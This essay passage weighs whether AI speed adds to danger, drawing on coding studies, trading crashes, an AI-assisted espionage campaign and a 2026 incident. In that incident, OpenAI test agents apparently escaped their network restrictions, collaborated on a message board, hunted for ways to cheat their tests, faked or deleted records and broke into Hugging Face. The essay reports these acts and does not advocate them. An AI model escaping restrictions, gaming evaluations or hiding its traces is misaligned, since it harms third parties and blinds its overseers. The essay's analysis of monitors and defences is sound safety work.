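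This problem is harder to fix in software firms' code review, where a colleague checks each change before it goes into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed the same developers for 28 months, from before most of them used AI, through a company's "2x" mandate, to when AI tools wrote most of their code. It examined where the extra work had gone, especially in review. The earlier studies it cites had mostly timed the writing of code. In randomised trials, developers finished tasks 21–56% faster with AI, although experienced open-source developers were 19% slower.

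Developers who used AI to review code had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes than those who didn't, according to a study at one large software company. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) draws on 24 interviews and 2,590 survey answers. The finding is only a correlation, and people with the most code to review may also be the most likely to try AI, which would hide some of its benefit. The strategies developers found most useful included giving reviewers more time and support, and having code authors catch more problems before review.

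Demirer, Musolff and Yang looked at finished products instead. In September 2026, MIT Sloan reported their finding that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads. If we treat these as speed-ups of 2.8 and 1.3, Amdahl's law implies that coding made up about 36% of the work behind a release. Even infinitely fast coding would then speed up releases by a factor of less than 1.6. This is a loose use of the law, because more activity isn't the same as faster work and 180% is the top of a range. Still, it shows how a large gain in one stage can produce only a modest gain overall.

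Firms can remove this limit if they are willing to work without human review. No one had to read every line of the Bun port, but most projects lack a test suite as thorough as Bun's. In his essay, Gwern cites the trading firm Knight Capital as an example of the pressure to take people out anyway. The firm could not have competed if it had waited for people to approve each trade, so no one was checking them when its automatic trading lost hundreds of millions of dollars.

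### Waiting for experiments

The critics' case is strongest in medicine. In January 2020, Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December, eleven months later. Infinitely fast thinking at the design stage would have saved less than 1% of that time. Most of the rest was spent making the vaccine, giving it to volunteers and waiting to see who fell ill.

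Even the scenarios fast-takeoff proponents describe include some waiting. A commenter on *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* quotes a scenario from Yudkowsky in which an AI emails a DNA sequence to a commercial laboratory, receives proteins by courier, and has molecular machines a few days later. The post's author replies that the parcel would contain very little protein, and that producing more would take laboratory space, equipment and permits. The commenter then suggests that self-copying machines could double every 100 seconds and extract uranium from the sea for weapons.

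Another commenter calculates that a single weapon would need the uranium from 18 cubic kilometres of seawater. The commenter's own figures actually work out to just under two cubic kilometres. That is still far too much water to process quickly or unnoticed, so fast copying doesn't help much when the raw material is spread so thinly.

Computer simulation can replace some experiments. Engineers try out most wing shapes on a computer before they build one, and protein-structure predictors have saved biologists a lot of laboratory work. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls it absurd to expect simulation to replace most experiments, because most of the simulations would need far too much computation. A simulation can also be slower than the thing it simulates, as the mouse cortex simulation was. If a system's behaviour is a long chain of steps, each depending on the last, there may be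 no shortcut. But a rough simulation can be valuable if it rules out nine in ten bad candidates before laboratory testing.

Researchers can also save time by running more experiments at once. Suppose they want to find the lowest effective dose of a drug among 1,023 possible doses, and each test takes a week. If they test one dose at a time and halve the range after each result, they need ten tests and ten weeks. If they test 31 doses in the first week and 31 in the second, they need 62 tests but only two weeks. If they test all 1,023 at once, they need one week. Running more tests at once can't reduce the total time below the duration of a single test, which is five years if the question is whether patients survive that long.

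Automated laboratories shorten the gaps between experiments, since a robot can start a new culture at three in the morning. More machines and night shifts could probably also remove most of the four-day wait for the contract laboratory's purity report. The chemistry and biology are harder to speed up. *E. coli* bacteria need about 20 minutes to divide even in good conditions, and a robot can't make them grow any faster.

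Amdahl's law also assumes that the work stays the same when the thinking speeds up. A fast thinker could think a hundred times as much about each result and perhaps need fewer experiments. If better planning halved the waiting in the ten-hour task, the task would take 2.56 hours, and the speed-up would rise from 2.5 to 3.9. How often extra thought can replace an experiment is probably the most important unknown, and none of the agent measurements above cover it.

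### A year in a day

Gwern's *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* examines the value of pure speed using a device from a Japanese cartoon. People spend a year in a sealed room while one day passes outside, so they think 365 times faster than everyone else. Gwern finds surprisingly few uses for it. Scientists would have to bring every book, chemical and spare part they needed, and one unanswered email could hold up a project for the rest of the year. Programmers would come out with a year's worth of new code, which somebody would have to review and test.

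An AI on a computer would avoid most of these problems. It could stay in touch with the world, although a web page that took one second to load would seem to take six minutes. It could order supplies when it needed them, and it wouldn't age. It could also work on something else while it waited, or slow itself down to save power. Gwern suspects that people who dismiss the value of speed are imagining the sealed room.

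This is a good reply to the claim that fast thinking would be useless, but it doesn't fully answer the critics of a fast takeoff. Switching to another task lets the AI get more done, but it doesn't make the first experiment finish any sooner. An AI with a thousand projects might make progress on one of them every hour, but if its plans depended on a particular vaccine or factory, it would have to wait almost as long as anyone else.

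### Which limit matters for which task?

The gains in this table assume that thinking becomes 100 times faster and everything else stays the same. The figures for coding and chemistry come from the measured shares of time, and the others are rough judgements.

| Task | Main limit | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a long proof | Thinking | Close to 100 times |
| Deciding during a live phone call | Delay before the answer | Right nearly always instead of half the time |
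| Carrying out developers' coding requests | A few slow programs | 1.7 times |
| Modelling heavy molecules | One scientific program | 1.2 times |
| Coding with a person who gives instructions | The person | 1.2 times |
| Building a factory | Construction, supplies and permits | Small |
| Measuring five-year survival | The five years | Almost none |

The gain for phone calls also requires fast network connections, because network delay adds to the response time just as the model's thinking does.

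Some of these limits are much easier to move than others. Programmers can speed up a slow program in weeks, and an AI that writes good code could help them. A company can decide tomorrow to stop waiting for a human reviewer, but it will then miss any mistakes the reviewer would have caught. A factory takes less time to build if many crews work at once and the permits come through quickly, which depends more on money and politics than on how fast anyone thinks. A five-year survival trial can end early only if doctors find an earlier sign that reliably predicts survival, and to know that the sign is reliable, they first need data from patients followed for five years.

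## How much does machine speed add to the danger?

The argument that speed makes AI more dangerous mostly concerns projects that can be finished quickly. A break-in to a computer network can be over in a weekend, whereas a five-year drug trial gives people plenty of time to notice what an AI is doing. A general system that calls narrow tools without waiting for anyone might finish a break-in before people can notice, understand and stop it. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* gives the example of a crime syndicate whose AGI hacks, impersonates and blackmails thousands of victims at once, while law enforcement "automates much more slowly".

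For this to work, the project has to be almost entirely digital, and the system needs tools that work on the target. Few steps can involve waiting for people or deliveries, and the defenders have to respond at a human pace. The attacker then wins the race if

$$T_{\text{attack}} < t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}},$$

where the defenders' clock starts when the attack does.

Suppose an attack takes a skilled person 20 hours and an AI two hours. If the defenders need three days to stop it, the person would succeed too, so the AI's speed adds nothing. If they need five minutes, both fail. Speed changes the result only if the defenders need between two and 20 hours, so in any real case we should ask whether a slower attacker would have beaten the same defenders.

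### Two trading failures

Even without a general AI, narrow programs can act too fast for people to keep up. On 6 May 2010, an American fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold faster when trading volume rose, regardless of price. According to the two American regulators that investigated, high-frequency trading programs bought some of the contracts and traded them rapidly with one another. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold even faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

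The sale began at 2:32 p.m. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange halted trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price then began to recover. By then the Dow Jones index was close to its low for the day, nearly 1,000 points down. Some shares kept falling for several minutes, and a few sold for a cent, but most had recovered by about three o'clock.

The regulators also found something close to a control, because the same company had sold just as many contracts in a day once before. That time, people entered some of the orders by hand and the programs took account of price, so the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell instead of 20 minutes. Speed was probably an important difference between the two sales, but it wasn't the only one, since traders were already nervous on the day of the crash.

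The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. Its engineers had installed new software on seven of eight servers, and the new orders triggered old code still on the eighth. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight's system made about four million trades. Someone making the same mistake by hand might have made a few hundred trades in that time.

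Knight's staff had a chance to prevent this. Starting about an hour and a half before the market opened, the system sent them 97 automatic emails about the error, and nobody acted on them. After the losses started, engineers removed the new software from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which made those fail too. Speed explains why the loss was so large, but the failure to stop it in time had more to do with how people handled the warnings.

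### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent ten days working out its extent, closing the attackers' accounts as it found them.

Claude did 80–90% of the work by Anthropic's estimate, mostly with security programs that anyone can obtain. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve moving from studying a network to attacking it. At its busiest, Claude made thousands of requests, often several a second. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and then corrected it.) No human hacker could keep up with several requests a second, but Claude may have reached that rate partly by running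 many copies at once.

The attackers lost some of this speed because Claude made mistakes. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret, so somebody had to check its findings. Waiting for human decisions slowed the campaign further. If each of six decisions took an hour, the campaign would take at least six hours no matter how fast Claude worked. The main benefit to the attackers was probably saving labour, since a small team could pursue thirty targets without hiring a team for each.

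### A network exercise with 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses a simulated company network to measure this kind of work. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32. The model did so in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt.

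AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens but set no time limit, so the duration has to be estimated. If the limit counts tokens that the model rereads at each step, and each step involves about 120,000 tokens, as in the developers' coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues studied, an attempt allows about 830 steps. If the model takes six seconds per step and tools take 60% of the total time, as they did in those sessions, the attempt would last about three and a half hours. That would be nearly six times as fast as a person, though security work may differ a good deal from ordinary coding.

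Running many copies can also make up for a low success rate. If attempts succeed 30% of the time and don't affect each other, ten attempts at once have a 97% chance of at least one success. But on a real network, the seven or so failures might set off alarms. AISI's network had no active defenders and no penalty for being noticed, so the exercise is evidence about how long an attack takes but not about how long defenders need.

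### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, which it had trained to be unusually persistent, could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with each other. They found ways around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

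Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that many agents had received tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, and looked for a way to cheat. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

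Most of these dates come from OpenAI's own technical report:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents in training runs start leaving each other messages, and some reach the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, but on-call staff advise that the test needn't stop |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over a shared software store, shuts it down and adds protections |
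| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up the main message board |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 13 July | The intrusion ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to agents attacking its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and begins containment |
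| 25 July | OpenAI stops all use of the internal model |

On 11 and 12 July, the agents went from running their first commands on one Hugging Face server to having administrator-level control of several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. At a tenth of that speed, the same progress would have taken more than five days. Hugging Face noticed the attack early the following week, so it would probably have caught slower agents before they got that far. Speed does seem to have mattered in that respect, though the weekend timing also helped the agents somewhat.

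But the pace of the attack was less superhuman than the 13 hours suggest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers, or one every 15 to 25 seconds, depending on whether we start from the break-in on 11 July or from the agents' escape attempts on 9 July. One person could type commands that fast for an hour or two. Spread over 700 agents, the actions average one per agent every three to five hours, though the log leaves out everything the agents did elsewhere. A person couldn't, however, keep going day and night while hundreds of colleagues looked for the next way in.

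Speed matters even less to OpenAI's part in the incident. OpenAI stopped the agents 12 days after they reached the internet in July and 23 days after the alarm in June. A patient human team could have done a great deal in that time. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* (Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, Reuters) reports that Hugging Face had already told the FBI by the time OpenAI got in touch. An earlier sign came to light only after OpenAI had published its August report. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, an independent researcher then found that agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts on 13 May and used them to send the site oddly formatted files.

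The number of agents probably mattered more. One agent found 14 working sets of Hugging Face login details and posted them on the board, where agents in later tests could use them. Some agents risked their own tasks on experiments so that the others could learn from the results. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone. The agents also had to spend effort on coordination, much as people do. One of them sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active and complained of "too many duplicate efforts".

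The agents also needed skill, since they found several weaknesses nobody had known about. The internal model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other 5%. OpenAI says the models are of comparable size, so they probably ran at similar speeds, and the internal model's training in persistence and teamwork may explain the difference between them. We would need to know how many agents of each model OpenAI launched to be sure. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI also found that some training runs had rewarded models for getting results by unintended methods.

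The agents also showed poor judgment. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the answers that would have passed their tests. They didn't use these answers because they assumed a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never set up such a check. The attack on Hugging Face, which seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the grading worked, was therefore unnecessary even for cheating. With faster thinking, the agents might have checked their assumption about the grader, or they might have attacked sooner.

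The damage was limited. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes an account that the agents reached only five customer datasets, all apparently related to the tests. He compares the breach with the Morris worm, a student's experiment that escaped in 1988 and disabled thousands of computers within about a day. The worm spread quickly to many machines but couldn't adapt to obstacles its author hadn't foreseen.

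Concealment could matter more than speed in a future attack, because defenders would be less likely to notice it. The agents worked hard to fake or delete their own records. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale fakes in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, all of them obvious experiments. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* on Planned Obsolescence, calls the breach a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

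### Can defenders work at the same speed?

Defenders can use AI too. Hugging Face has a language model sort through its security alerts, and connections between several alerts revealed the attack. The company then had AI agents analyse the log of 17,000 actions, which took hours instead of the usual days.

The investigation could have gone even faster. Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. OpenAI had switched off the equivalent safeguards on the attacking agents to see what they were capable of. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. Hugging Face advises other companies to have such a model ready in advance.

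AI also makes mistakes in analysis that people have to find. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If the average was three million tokens, one person reading full-time would need about 80 years, so they gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol. It missed a large amount of data in one case and made up differences between datasets in another. It also described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code in misleadingly mild terms. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

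In June, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the people who looked into it let the test continue, so a faster tool would have made no difference. An automatic rule could have stopped the test without waiting for them, but such a rule also stops harmless work. If a company runs 10,000 tests a day and the alarm goes off wrongly in 1% of them, the rule will interrupt 100 good tests every day, and staff will soon want to make the alarm less sensitive. Satter and colleagues' sources say that OpenAI often runs several evaluations at once, so fast that employees already struggle to keep up with the data.

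A fast defence doesn't have to be intelligent, as the five-second trading halt of 2010 showed. Such a pause does little harm if the alarm is false. Defenders also control the machines, so they may be able to end an attack with a single step, such as cutting off the network, while the attacker has to get many steps right. Defenders lose this advantage if the system that detects the attack has no authority to cut anything off.

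Commenters under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* discussed the same question for much more capable systems. One expected "military" AIs, working with people and running on better hardware, to hunt down any AI that escaped. Another replied that such defenders would have to exist, have enough freedom to act and really be trying to do their job. They would also have to be intelligent enough, because extra speed would not help them understand a trick that was beyond them.

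This reply is right that speed can't replace skill, and it points to a difficulty in building the defence. If developers can't make a general system behave reliably, a powerful AI defender may be as dangerous as the system it is meant to stop. A narrower defender that can only pause a program or close a connection avoids much of that risk but will probably catch fewer attacks.

### Is fast hardware too scarce to misuse?

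The commenter who expected AI defenders also thought that an escaped AI would run so slowly on ordinary computers that it would be "effectively dead". The commenter's design for a very fast machine gives every weight in the model its own multiplying circuit. For a model with 175 billion weights, that design would need about 310,000 times as many of these circuits as an H100 chip has. Only a few places could have such machines, so governments could record where they were and who bought them.

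The other commenter answered that a capable AI might redesign itself to run well on old hardware, and that special AI chips might be everywhere by then. The first replied that no redesign can achieve some speedups on chips that lack the right circuits. Both points seem reasonable, but the recorded attacks raise a more immediate problem. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on computers OpenAI had assigned to them, so a register of AI chips would have shown none out of place. The hackers of 2025 opened accounts with Anthropic, so they didn't need AI chips of their own.

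Ordinary commercial hardware was enough for both attacks, and neither needed a machine a million times faster than a brain. A modest amount of that hardware can already run a useful model. A commenter under Hugging Face's disclosure says four of Nvidia's small Spark computers can run GLM-5.2 well enough to investigate an attack. If so, attackers could run it on the same equipment, although a few small machines couldn't support hundreds of agents at once.

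An AI's dependence on large data centres does make it easier to stop once somebody knows what to look for. Anthropic could close the hackers' accounts, and OpenAI could shut down its agents by stopping the tests. The July attack had already begun to wind down on the 12th, when many of the agents' runs ended. Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many ended then, but there is no sign that anyone was trying to stop the attack. Tracking hardware could therefore do a lot to contain an AI that has to steal computing power, but much less to prevent harm by one running where its owner put it.

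### Do slow physical steps protect people?

Building a weapon or a factory takes time however fast the planner thinks, and this gives people a chance to notice. But someone can steal money, copy private data or shut down a hospital's computers without building anything. And physical steps are a warning only if people recognise them. An order for laboratory equipment looks much the same whether the customer is planning a vaccine or a weapon, and an AI can make the order even harder to recognise by splitting it among ten suppliers.

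The most extreme version of the threat is Bostrom's fast takeoff, in which the AI improves itself so quickly that people have almost no time to respond. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that claims of such rapid growth need much stronger evidence than anyone has offered, partly because good ideas become harder to find. For example, the productivity of computer chip research fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, and the industry maintained its rate of progress only by spending far more on research.

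Researchers who thought 100 times as fast would more than offset a decline of that size, but productivity would keep falling, so they would have to keep getting faster. Thorstad's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt a takeoff lasting only days.

The argument from diminishing returns to research is much weaker against the smaller threat of a digital attack that ends before anyone responds, because such an attack doesn't require the AI to improve at all. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on the same two models throughout the weekend. To withstand a similar attack, a company has to shorten the time it takes to notice an intruder, decide what to do and shut the intruder out.
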